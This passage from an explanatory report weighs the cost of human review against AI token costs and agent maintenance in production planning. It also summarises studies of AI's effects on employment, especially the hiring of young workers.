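| Review per cycle | Cost of review | Cost of tokens | Total working time | Cut in hours | Cut in cost |
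| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 hours | $2,400 | $800 | 200 hours | 80% | 79% |
| 150 hours | $12,000 | $4,000 | 320 hours | 68% | 63% |
| 300 hours | $24,000 | $8,000 | 470 hours | 53% | 43% |

If the system makes 3,000 product forecasts and a planner needs six minutes to check each one, checking 10% of them would take 30 hours, checking half would take 150, and checking them all would take 300. The company could keep most of the hours it saved by checking only a tenth of the forecasts, such as those for the products with the highest sales and those that changed most since the last plan.

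If the 83% already includes review, the effect is much smaller. Review can then take at most the remaining 170 hours, which cost $13,600. At the same ratio, tokens would cost at most about $4,500, so variable costs would fall by at least 77%.

The ratio could be quite different in planning. Review time depends on how many forecasts people check and how long each one takes, while the token bill depends largely on which model the company uses. According to McKinsey, a million output tokens cost about $30 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in early July 2026, and $1.25 with an earlier lightweight model. Switching to the cheaper model would cut the token bill by about 96% but wouldn't save any review time, and review could take longer if the cheaper model made more mistakes. McKinsey therefore recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person.

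The saving can also be large even when review takes a large share. In McKinsey's example of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven AI agents, yet the total cost per customer falls from about $50–$150 to about $10–$30, a cut of 80% at either end of the range. The example is illustrative and uses standard benchmarks, so it shows that such a saving is plausible, not that a bank has achieved it.

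Companies also pay fixed costs for each agent, including computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain it. McKinsey says agents in use often need adjusting every couple of days. These costs matter less when an agent handles more work. In one of McKinsey's examples, an agent that takes on 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the customers raises that to only $15,000 to $20,000.

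A company may plan only four times a year, so it spreads the fixed cost of its agents over few plans. Suppose the manufacturer pays $60,000 a year to maintain its agents. In the first row of the table, it saves about $253,000 a year before that cost and $193,000 after it. A smaller company whose plans take a fifth of the time would save about $51,000 before the same cost and lose about $9,000 after it. This may be one reason large organisations use agents more, although they also tend to have more technical staff. Planning more often would spread the cost over more plans, but this would help the smaller company only if the extra plans were worth something.

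### Effects on employment

The hours AI could save are a poor guide to how many jobs it will eliminate. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of American working hours, but they stress that this isn't a forecast of job losses. They also found that more than 70% of the skills employers look for are useful both in work that can be automated and in work that can't.

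Direct evidence on planners' jobs is scarce. In McKinsey's survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. Supply chain management, where many production and inventory planners work, was one of the two areas where respondents most often expected cuts. But in every business function, fewer respondents reported cuts over the past year than had predicted them in the previous survey.

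DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, describes AI's net effect on employment as still uncertain. It reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and IT. "Finance" here means the industry, such as banks and insurers, so this isn't evidence that manufacturers are dismissing their financial planners.

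Studies from 2026 find that companies are hiring fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records and found no widespread job losses. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, leaving it 19% lower in the exposed occupations than if it had kept pace. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The researchers caution that they haven't shown AI to be the cause, since the gap shrinks when they account for education and some of the trends began before generative AI. In France, *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, while total employment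 at firms that use AI intensively didn't differ significantly from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. If finance departments follow the American pattern, they will probably hire fewer junior analysts before they dismiss experienced planners, which would make it harder to train future reviewers.
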